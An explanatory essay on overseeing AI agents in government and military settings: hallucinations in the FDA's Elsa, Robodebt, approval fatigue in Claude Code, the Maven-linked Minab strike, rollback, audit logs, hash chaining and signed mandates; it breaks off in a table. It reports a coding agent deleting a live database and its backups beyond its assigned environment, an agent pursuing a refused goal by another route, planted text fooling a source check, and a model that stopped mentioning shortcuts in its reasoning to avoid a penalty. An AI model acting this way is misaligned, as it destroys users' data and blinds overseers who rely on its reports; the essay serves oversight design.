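In July 2025, CNN reported on Elsa, the FDA's assistant, after speaking to six current and former employees. Three had found Elsa useful for tasks such as meeting notes, and three said that it made up studies, according to Gizmodo. It also misrepresented real studies. One source told CNN that staff could not rely on any answer they were too busy to verify, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

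The FDA's parent department replied that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. But the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, told CNN that Elsa "could potentially hallucinate", according to Futurism. A month earlier, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, agency officials had said that Elsa could not hallucinate when staff used it with document libraries.

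The officials' claim is partly right about one kind of error. If Elsa may cite only documents in a library, ordinary software can reject any citation that isn't there, which should stop Elsa from inventing whole studies. Someone still has to read the cited study to see whether Elsa has described it correctly, because the software can't check that.

The interviews do not give an error rate, and some of the experiences may have come from early versions. The seriousness of an error also depends on what staff used Elsa for. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that most used it for its "organization abilities", which included finding studies and summarising meetings. A made-up study in a search for evidence is a much more serious problem than a clumsy sentence in meeting notes.

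According to Athni, the FDA has since replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, and in May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 alongside HALO. Access to the agency's own records should make Elsa less likely to invent sources, and newer models are generally more capable. But Athni reports no measured error rate for the old or the new version, so the public cannot tell how much more reliable Elsa has become. The FDA could find out by having reviewers check a random sample of Elsa's answers against the original documents.

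### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved no language model, shows what can happen when a government ties data matching to automatic action. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the incomes people reported while on benefits with their annual incomes in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the difference between this average and the reported income as a possible overpayment.

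A person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. Their yearly total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore suggests that they hid A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The tax record and the match are both correct, but the query is wrong because a yearly total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

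The scheme then left the person to disprove the result, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they did not respond, the averaged figure could become a debt. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies by hand, and doing so would often have shown that the person had changed jobs or stopped working.

In November 2019 Australia's Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, after the government conceded the case. In 2020 the government said it would refund about A$721 million for 470,000 debts. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

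Robodebt used a fixed formula, so once the court had rejected income averaging, the government could work out which debts depended on it. An agent that writes a new query for each case might average one person's income and use the next person's payslips. To find everyone it had wronged, an agency would have to examine the query behind each decision.

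## Human sign-off and the power to undo

The search at the hypothetical benefits agency flagged 3,898 people, and 1,998 of them were entitled to their payments. If the agent can stop payments without approval, all 1,998 lose their money. Agencies usually try to prevent this with human sign-off, a named person's approval of a specific action before it takes effect. Reviewers will still miss some errors, so an agency also needs ways to slow changes down and reverse them.

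### Approval, review and responsibility

Suppose a reviewer examines every proposed suspension, accepts all the correct ones and catches 80% of the wrong ones. About 1,600 people keep their payments because of the review, and about 400 others wrongly lose theirs. At five minutes per case, the work takes about 325 hours, or eight weeks for one full-time employee. Of the 2,300 suspensions that go ahead, 17% are wrong, compared with 51% without the review.

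An agency can say that people oversee its agent without having this kind of approval in mind:

| Arrangement | At the benefits agency | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one action | A caseworker accepts or rejects each suspension before it takes effect | Prevents that particular mistake |
| Reviewing a sample afterwards | An analyst examines 200 of the suspensions a month later | Measures the error rate and may prevent repeats |
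| Bearing responsibility | The head of the payments office answers for wrong suspensions | Gives someone a reason to fix the process |

A random sample of 200 from the 2,300 suspensions would contain about 35 wrong ones. Reviewers could use it to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, which is enough to show that the search needs repair. But the other 365 people wrongly suspended would stay without money until someone looked at their cases. Sampling is also weaker when errors are rare. If only 1% of the suspensions were wrong, a sample of 200 would have about a 13% chance of containing none of them.

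Responsibility can fall on someone who had no part in the decision, such as a minister, or too little control over it, such as a caseworker. The caseworker's name is on the approval, but other people set the matching threshold and the caseload and chose what appears on the screen. If the agency holds only the caseworker responsible for the 400 mistakes, the people who could have prevented most of them have little reason to try.

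### Actions that run and actions that wait

In Palantir's chatbot builder, an action can run automatically or wait for the user's confirmation. A reply to a forum question from AryanThadani02, in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, explains the difference. In manual mode, the agent fills in the values the action needs, and the user can correct them before confirming. In automatic mode, the agent applies the action based on its standing instructions and the user's message. In both modes, the agent asks the user for any missing values.

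At the benefits agency, manual mode might show the caseworker a form with a claim number, an end date and a reason. Editing is useful because a caseworker who can only accept or reject the form may accept a suspension with a slightly wrong date to avoid starting again. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds the same choice of approving, editing or rejecting in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. Other products let the user attach comments to a decision.

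The form may not show everything the action does. According to the forum reply, an action can edit the ontology, call a function or contact an outside system. A caseworker who confirms an end date might also be sending a letter to the pensioner's bank.

*Agentic Workflows in Foundry* recommends separating three jobs. The agent reasons about what should happen, other software executes the change, and a person, a program or a test verifies the outcome. For agents that write a lot of data, Palantir suggests having the agent return a "typed proposal" (a structured record with fixed fields) and having ordinary software save the change.

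A proposal to suspend a payment could contain the claim number, the end date, the entry in the death register and the match score. Software could then reject any proposal without a register entry before a caseworker reviewed it. The agent would also not need permission to suspend payments itself.

Palantir lists verification as the last job, which suits changes that the agency can easily reverse. But a person needs to verify a proposed suspension before the software executes it. If the software executes every proposal it receives, the agent in effect acts alone, whatever its formal rights.

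Builders also have to decide which actions should wait for human approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The benefits agency might block changes to bank details, allow draft notes and send suspensions to a caseworker.

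*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working version of this idea, on a platform where scientists use agents to run computing jobs. By default, the agent may read anything and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It needs confirmation to submit a job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because a write there could change the agent's own permission settings. A benefits agency should protect those settings in the same way, but it should not let agents read freely, because reading someone's tax return can itself be a harm.

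### What an approver must see

Approval prompts often don't tell the approver what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

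"Suspend claim 48213?" is just as uninformative. A caseworker deciding about a pensioner's income needs much more:

| What the approver must see | Poor version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| The exact change | "Suspend claim" | "$1,000 a month stops on December 1, and a letter goes to the bank" |
| The source records | "Claimant deceased" | The death entry beside the benefit record, with the 54% match score and the date of the copy |
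| The alternatives | Accept or reject | Write to the pensioner first, hold the case for a week or send it to a specialist |
| The effect on the person | Nothing | "This is the claimant's only recorded income. The agency can repay arrears but not late rent fees." |

The source records should be the originals, because the agent's summary may contain an invented fact or have been influenced by text that someone planted in a letter.

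The last row covers whether the agency can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, recommends that permission prompts show this, because two actions of the same type can carry very different risks. Stopping a payment is much riskier when it is someone's only income than when it is one of several sources, even though the agent uses the same tool.

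A screen with more information takes longer to read and gives the approver access to more personal data. The agency could reduce both problems by showing the few fields that most often reveal a mistake and linking to the rest.

### Whether sign-off makes an agent safe

People who rely on sign-off assume that the approver has enough time, the right information, the skill to recognise an error and the freedom to refuse. An approver with all four would stop most harmful actions before they took effect. If any one is missing, a mistaken suspension can go ahead with a caseworker's approval on record.

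#### Time

An agent can propose suspensions much faster than people can check them. If the benefits agency gives one caseworker a 40-hour week to check all 3,898 cases, each case gets 37 seconds, which is barely enough time to open the two original records, let alone compare them.

The agency could add staff or raise the matching threshold so that the search flags fewer people. A higher threshold would leave more time for each case, but the search would miss more ineligible people. The agency shouldn't keep the same number of cases, cut the time for each and assume that the reviewer will still catch 80%.

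#### Information

Extra time helps little if the approver reviews only the data the agent used. A caseworker could study a wrongly merged record for an hour and see no sign of the error, so the approver needs to check the original records or phone the pensioner.

#### Skill and attention

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough, can also lead people to approve errors they know how to recognise. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

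That figure alone does not establish carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the company running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer:

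| Who refused the dangerous command | Cases out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89% |
| Auto mode but not the tester | 800 | 76% |
| The tester but not auto mode | 6 | 0.6% |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Using both checks would have helped little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943. An agency that puts a tired reviewer behind an automated check should not expect the reviewer to catch much of what the check missed.

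Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm them. People may be more careful with their own systems, although their settings suggest otherwise. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

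The 13.6% figure does not apply directly to the benefits agency. Each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, while about half of the proposed suspensions are wrong. A caseworker who keeps finding mistakes is likely to look harder for more. But the danger in those commands was clear, while a wrong suspension looks just like a right one until someone opens the records.

The agency can still use the approval rate to spot a problem. If a caseworker approved 97% of the 3,898 proposals, at least 1,881 people would wrongly lose their payments, even if all 117 rejections were correct. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors would approve about 59% of the proposals.

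Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern. But plans come up less often than permission requests, and their purpose is easier to judge. The benefits agency could have a supervisor approve the search rule before the agent applies it to anyone. This would catch a bad rule, such as suspending benefits on any match above 50%, but it would miss incorrect matches when the rule itself is sound.

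Replacing the caseworker with an automated reviewer might not prevent wrongful suspensions. Auto mode looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's request. A suspension that the caseworker asked for might pass this check even if the pensioner is alive. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents. They found that current systems often make users choose between repeated approval and automated review that they cannot inspect.

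#### Freedom to refuse

A caseworker may recognise a mistake and approve it anyway. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval can reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. Caseworkers have an incentive to approve if the benefits agency measures them by cases closed and requires a written explanation for a rejection but only one click for an approval.

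Refusing one action may not stop the agent from pursuing the same result by other means. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes this as useful when the person objected only to the method, but it becomes a problem when the person objected to the purpose. If a caseworker refuses to suspend a pension and the agent then proposes reducing it to zero, the software should treat the second proposal as already refused.

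#### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that these conditions hold often enough for governments to depend on them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies give faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy. Agencies and suppliers can blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong.

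One reply to Green is that an imperfect reviewer is better than none. At the benefits agency, review cuts the number of wrong suspensions from 1,998 to 400. The reply holds if the agency would otherwise have let the agent act alone, since sign-off then spared about 1,600 people. But if the agency would not have run the search without a reviewer, sign-off led to 400 people wrongly losing their payments.

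Green would require agencies to present evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. The benefits agency could collect this evidence much as Anthropic did, by mixing proposals with known errors into the caseworkers' queue and counting how many the caseworkers catch. The software would have to block these test proposals from taking effect.

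### Maven and the Minab school strike

In the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, decisions that need human sign-off come very quickly. A user can select a target that software has detected, compare the aircraft or weapons available and order a strike, all in one interface, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war.

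The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone had to check a target, because many people worked in parallel and could have prepared some targets in advance.

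On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead differ, but most reports give more than 150, including about 120 children.

The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation. Members of Congress demanded them in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. They were still unpublished on November 26, when O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reviewed the war. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what people involved in the review told Bloomberg. Their account bears on each condition for effective sign-off:

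| Condition | What the officials and Bloomberg's reporting describe |
|---|---|
| Time | Work on target lists shrank from hours to minutes, and the pace left less time for extra confirmation |
| Information | Databases still listed the site as military, although walls had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017 |
| Skill | Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, for reasons that remain unclear |
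| Freedom to refuse | The administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one |

One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A careful reviewer of that database would have found the same military label, so more time with it might not have saved the school. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a short search outside the platform could have revealed that the label conflicted with public information.

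These accounts do not show which failure was decisive or how much the software contributed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Maven includes language-model tools, but no public evidence shows that a language model recommended the school as a target or that an agent was involved.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence points to a failure of its software. According to a person familiar with the work, the company has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These features suggest that such checks were possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide them before the strike.

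Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, told the BBC that "there's always a human in the loop", in an interview that MyJoyOnline republished. Asked whether commanders under time pressure might have their officers rubber-stamp Maven's output, he said that was a question for the military. The defence publication Janes describes a Palantir example in which the platform sent a target to an aircraft's computer and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. The pilot was in the loop but had little chance to examine the evidence.

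Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar defence in June. Claude was running on Maven at the time of the strike. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said it had not violated the company's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". He also said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that a company that does not know how its model was used cannot know whether a human made the final decision. Even if a person did approve the strike, their approval would not show that they had the time or information to judge it.

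Palantir refers questions about responsibility to the military, Anthropic points to the human who decided, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. That finding concerns the state's duty to the people in the building and would apply with or without Maven.

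Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. Such a check can help prevent the next mistaken strike. A benefits agency can also repair much of the harm from a wrong suspension if it finds the mistake soon enough.

### Slowing changes down and reversing them

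Staging means applying changes to a copy of the data before changing the real records. The benefits agency's software could apply all 3,898 suspensions to a copy and report the totals to a supervisor. If the agency normally suspends 150 payments a month, the supervisor would see 26 months' worth in a single run and ask why. A caseworker reviewing individual cases might not notice the unusual total.

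A batch limit restricts how many changes can take effect before someone checks the results. If the agency allowed 50 suspensions before a check, about 26 of the first 50 would be wrong. A supervisor who found them could stop the run before it reached the other 1,972 people. The limit has to count all of the agent's changes, because an agent could get around a per-request limit by making more requests. Anthropic built a related stop into auto mode, which returns Claude Code to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

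With delayed effect, a change waits for a set period after someone approves it. The benefits agency could write to each person three weeks before their payment stops. If 90% of the 400 people whom the reviewer missed replied in time, only 40 would lose their payments. But the agency would also spend another three weeks paying the 1,900 people who are truly ineligible. At $1,000 a month each, that would cost about $1.3 million, some of which the agency might recover.

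The agency should not repeat the mistake of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which treated silence as agreement. A pensioner may be in hospital, or the letter may have gone to the wrong address because of the same faulty match that caused the suspension. If someone does not reply, the agency should try to reach them another way before it stops their payments.

Rollback means returning records to their earlier state. Restoring Sunday's copy of the whole database on Wednesday would erase three days of caseworkers' work along with the agent's changes. The agency needs to reverse only the agent's changes, so it has to keep the old value of every field the agent alters. It also has to check whether anyone has edited the record since. If a caseworker has already restored a payment at a lower rate after an appeal, an automatic rollback could overwrite the correct amount.

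A suspension may reach the payment and correspondence systems before anyone reverses it. Each system then needs its own correction, because rolling back the platform's record doesn't pay the arrears or recall a letter. For every action an agent may take, the agency should therefore define a second action that repairs the effects of the first, and require stricter approval where no such repair exists.

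### Backups beyond the agent's rights

Rollback also fails if the agent can delete the earlier records. Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a coding agent deleted a live customer database and its backups in nine seconds at PocketOS, a small private company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS had assigned the agent to a test environment, which it had reportedly separated from its live systems.

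An account by Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, indicates gaps in PocketOS's safeguards, although the group suggests that PocketOS "had covered all its bases". If the agent could delete the live database, it was not fully separated from that database, and if it could also delete the backups, they offered no protection against it. The group also quotes the agent's later statement that it had "guessed instead of verifying". A model produces such an explanation in response to a question, so the statement is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, and it is more useful to examine what the agent had access to.

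No approver can intervene within nine seconds of a deletion starting, so the benefits agency has to prevent the deletion by leaving "delete a backup" out of *A*, the agent's scope. It must also keep the backup system's credentials out of any file or settings the agent can read. Delegation alone would not be enough, because a database administrator may have the right to delete backups, and an agent with a broad scope would have the same right when working for that administrator.

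Backups are safest under a separate account that no agent or ordinary administrator can use. The storage system should prevent anyone from deleting them for a fixed period, such as 90 days. The agency should also practise restoring them, since it may otherwise discover only in an emergency that a table is missing.

A backup from the previous night does not include the current day's work. If an agent deleted the benefits database at four in the afternoon, the agency could restore the records as they stood at midnight but would lose every approval caseworkers had made since. To recover those approvals, it would need a record of them that the agent could not also delete.

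## Audit logs: what must be recorded to reconstruct an agent's work

An audit log is a protected record of who or what performed each operation, when, and under what authority. The hypothetical benefits agency could use one to recover lost approvals after a deletion, but will need it far more often to explain decisions. If a pensioner reports that their payment has stopped because they were wrongly recorded as dead, the agency has to find out what the agent read, what it changed and who approved the change.

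A log alerts nobody unless it is monitored, meaning that a person or a program examines it in time to respond. It is evidence only if an outsider, such as a court or an auditor, can rely on it without having to trust the agency that kept it. If a log recorded 2,300 suspensions in one week, a supervisor monitoring it would learn on the first day that the number was unusual. If the log was also reliable evidence, a pensioner's lawyer could use it to confirm that nobody edited an approval after the complaint arrived. An agency may have a log without monitoring or evidence. The IRS, for example, said that a Treasury security centre monitored its privileged accounts but could not show auditors any evidence of it.

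### The fields for one operation

Suppose the agent suspended the payment on claim 48213 because of a wrong match. A complete record would look like this:

| Field | Record for claim 48213 |
|---|---|
| Person | Caseworker 212, who started the run |
| Agent identity | The agent's own ID and the number of the run |
| Purpose | Review of payments after death |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model release and version 14 of the standing instructions |
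| Tool call | "Suspend payment", effective December 1, requested at 2:04 p.m. on November 24 |
| Rows returned | From a search earlier in the run: death entry 7731 and the benefit record, as copied on November 22, with a 54% match score |
| Change made | Monthly payment reduced from $1,000 to $0 |
| Approval and policy applied | Caseworker 212 accepted at 2:06 p.m., under a rule that allowed proposals with match scores above 50% |

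The log must record the model and prompt versions because the same request can produce different searches after a supplier updates the model or a builder edits the instructions.

Existing agent records often lack some of these fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which a program checked saved agent records for rule violations. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because the records did not show that someone had approved them.

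The software around the model should write the log, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The software should record which tool call returned each piece of text, rather than copy a source label from the text itself. Anyone can type "verified by the death register" in a letter, and in the same study a single planted line of this kind defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

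### Reconstructing a wrongful suspension

The pensioner on claim 48213 calls on December 3. An analyst finds the record by its claim number and works backwards:

1. The change field contains the old amount, so a caseworker can restore the $1,000 that day.
2. The rows show that death entry 7731 belongs to someone with the same surname and birthday but a different first name.
3. The policy field leads to the rule's history, where the analyst finds that a builder lowered the match threshold from 90% to 50% on November 16.
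4. The approval times show that caseworker 212 accepted 40 proposals in 20 minutes, or one every 30 seconds.
5. The analyst searches for other suspensions since November 16 with match scores below 90% and finds 61.

The last step may help people who have not yet noticed that their payment stopped. A caseworker can check all 61 cases in about five hours, at five minutes per case.

Now suppose the agency had given the agent a service identity and kept only the database's log of changes. The log's only line about the suspension would show that the account "benefits-agent" set claim 48213 to "suspended" at 2:06 p.m. on November 24. The analyst could still reverse the suspension but couldn't tell who asked for it, whether anyone approved it, which death entry the agent relied on or which rule allowed it. An honest mistake would look the same as a caseworker using the agent against a former spouse.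 If the account made 2,300 suspensions in that period, the agency would have to recheck them all, which would take about 190 hours.

### DOGE's access to Treasury payment systems

The US Treasury had a similar problem with human users. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) examines how the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which processes payments for most federal bodies, oversaw two members of the Treasury's DOGE team in early 2025.

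One employee with "over the shoulder" access had no account on the payment systems but could ask bureau staff to open any of them and show particular data. The bureau could not provide a complete list of the systems the employee saw, because this kind of access leaves no logs linked to the person watching. Similarly, when caseworkers use a database through a service identity, the database's log does not identify them.

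The other employee had an account that could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. For about a day the bureau also mistakenly let this employee change data in one of them, the system that agencies use to submit payments. GAO reviewed the account's logs and found no evidence of changes. GAO could not have done this check for someone who worked through other people's accounts.

GAO also assessed three monitoring controls. The bureau fully met two, by collecting logs and reviewing them regularly, but only partly met the third, identifying unauthorised use. On January 30, 2025, the second employee emailed an unencrypted file to two DOGE team members at another agency without approval. The file listed names and payment amounts for more than 350 people. Bureau staff reviewed daily reports of outgoing emails that contained personal information, but those reports left out emails to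 other federal agencies. The bureau found the email only when it examined the employee's laptop, after the employee resigned on February 6.

Treasury lawyers said that reviewing every such email to other agencies would be infeasible. GAO recommended that the bureau either review them all or automatically block unencrypted payment information, and the bureau agreed to add controls. A benefits agency would probably face the same choice, because an agent can produce far more log entries than anyone can read.

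The bureau's later assessment of the email is a small example of missing evidence. Officials called the disclosure low risk and said they had discussed it with the privacy office. They could not document whether the privacy officer agreed, because the conversation was by phone and the officer had since retired.

### Why reads matter as much as writes

An agency can't find out who saw a tax return unless it logs reads. Comparing a record with a backup can reveal a change even without a log, but a search leaves the data unchanged. TIGTA, for instance, needed access logs to conclude that nobody had made unauthorised use of taxpayer records on the IRS platform.

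Reads also help explain changes, as the read of death entry 7731 does for claim 48213. Even an empty result can matter. Suppose the agent searches for an open appeal and finds none because it runs with the permissions of a caseworker who cannot see appeals. An analyst with wider access who repeats the search will find the appeal and may conclude that the agent ignored it. The log should therefore record both the rows each search returned and the access rules the platform applied to it.

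In describing its AI architecture, Palantir promises "logging for every action taken by human users or AI agents". It also says customers can trace a chain of linked executions, which would help if an agent's change triggered an automation that stopped a payment. But an "action" in Palantir's ontology is something that changes data or affects an outside system, so this promise alone does not guarantee that the log lists the rows each search returned.

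*Agentic Workflows in Foundry* describes a fuller record, the session, in a newer Palantir feature for building agents. A session is "the durable record of a run" and includes messages, tool calls, tool results and structured data about the run's state. The tool results should show what the agent read. Palantir also warns that the value an agent returns at the end of a run may not include changes it made during the run, so a developer who saves only that value could miss a suspension.

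Someone may still be able to edit or delete a durable session, so the agency would need to know who has that access and how long the platform keeps sessions. For example, when Palantir's Logic functions run with user permissions, their logs last 24 hours, but a pensioner may take weeks to complain.

### Hash chaining

Hash chaining makes later edits to a log detectable. Each entry has a hash, a short code that changes if the entry's contents do. In a chained log, that hash also depends on the hash before it:

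*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ∥ means joining the two end to end, and *H* is the function that calculates the hash. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
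| 1 | The agent reads death entry 7731 | 4c1 | 4c1 |
| 2 | Caseworker 212 approves the suspension | 9e7 | 2b0 |
| 3 | The platform stops the payment | d35 | 81f |

Suppose an administrator changes "212" to "305" in entry 2 to protect a colleague. The entry no longer matches its hash, 9e7. If the administrator replaces that hash with 2b0, entry 3 no longer matches its own hash, which was calculated using 9e7. An administrator who controls the whole log can recalculate both hashes and leave no visible inconsistency in the chain.

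Someone outside the agency can detect the edit if they hold the latest hash. If the state auditor received d35 on the evening of November 24 and the log now ends in 81f, the auditor knows that someone has altered it. The auditor can't tell from d35 alone which entry changed, and the hash doesn't protect entries added after the auditor received it.

The chain also doesn't establish that the log is complete or that its entries are true. If the agent read a neighbour's tax return through a tool that writes no log entry, all three hashes would still be correct. They would also be correct if a colleague had clicked "accept" on caseworker 212's unlocked computer, even though the entry would name the wrong person.

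### Mandato's signed permissions

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) addresses missing log entries with a proxy, a program that relays and logs every call between an agent and its tools. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot bypass it. This works only if the agency configures every tool this way, including old ones that somebody once connected directly.

The proxy checks each call against a mandate, a digitally signed document that sets out what an agent may do on someone's behalf. At the benefits agency, the head of payments might sign a mandate that lets one agent suspend payments in one county until December 31, for reviews of payments made after a recipient's death. The mandate could cap suspensions at 50 a day and require a person to confirm each one. The proxy allows the call, sends it to a person or denies it. It denies any call that no valid mandate covers,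 and no language model takes part in the decision.

Each log entry records the call, the decision, the exact version of the mandate and the result of every condition the proxy checked. This would give the benefits agency a detailed "policy applied" field, even for blocked calls. If a manager later approves a blocked call, the system adds a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged.

Mandato chains the entries and periodically gets an outside timestamp for a summary of the latest batch. Racioppi plans to use "qualified" timestamps, which European Union law presumes accurate unless someone shows otherwise. Racioppi acknowledges that an agency could still suppress entries before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or a second party that also signs.

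Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results. In the planned tests, the proxy should delay calls that need no confirmation by at most 5% of the tool's typical running time in at least 95% of cases. Every call that reaches a tool should have a log entry, even when testers restart the proxy or make parts of it fail. Racioppi also plans to measure how often people abandon confirmation requests. So far, Mandato is evidence that such a system can be specified in detail, but not that it works under load.

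Even a finished version might not have prevented the suspension of claim 48213. The agent used a permitted tool in the right county and a caseworker confirmed the call, so every condition could have been met. Racioppi argues more generally that the conditions limit an agent's authority but can't give it good judgement.

### What a log of tool calls misses

During a long run, the software around the model shortens the conversation, saves notes for later runs and reloads them. If the software drops a caseworker's instruction to leave out anyone with an open appeal, a log of tool calls will show an ordinary suspension but not the lost instruction. This may happen often. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which automatic summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

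One proposal is to keep a hash-chained record for each of eight points where information moves into, within or out of an agent's run. For example, when the software summarises a conversation, it records which instructions the summary kept. When it carries out an approved action, it records how many times that approval has been used, because a run that restarts after a crash could otherwise repeat the action. When it saves a note, it records the sources, so that a claim from an anonymous letter, such as "a relative may have died", is not treated as established fact a month later.

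To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia built a version of it and ran 240 multi-step tasks. Half were harmless, and the other half contained faults of six kinds, including planted instructions, lost constraints, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks:

| What the software recorded | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
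| Standard tracing of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| The new records, with fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The new records, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The new records caught 118 of the 120 faults, while the log of tool calls caught 20. Standard tracing flagged many harmless runs because it kept no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked unauthorised.

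Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of the new records to find out which mattered most. With the full records, the software identified the faulty step in 98.3% of cases. This fell to 48.3% without the links between each piece of text and its source, 65.0% without the details of approvals and restored states, and 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after rewriting. An agency that can't record everything at once should probably start with the source links.

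The same researchers chose the faults and designed the records to reveal them, so the high scores are not surprising. They acknowledge that the design still needs broader tests with live models in real use. Their results therefore support the claim that a log of tool calls misses important faults more strongly than the claim that the new records would catch 98% of faults at a benefits agency.

The extra records are small and quick to write. They average 524 bytes, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte. Writing one usually took between 12 and 22 microseconds, or about 82 microseconds when the software summarised a conversation. Checks that need a language model are slower and more expensive.

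### Whether written reasoning can explain an action

The fields described so far don't record why the model proposed a suspension. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and an agency might be tempted to save this text as the explanation. For claim 48213, the model might write, "The surname and birthday match, so this is probably the same person."

A training run at Google gives a reason for caution. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model could reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts. Cheng quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

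| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
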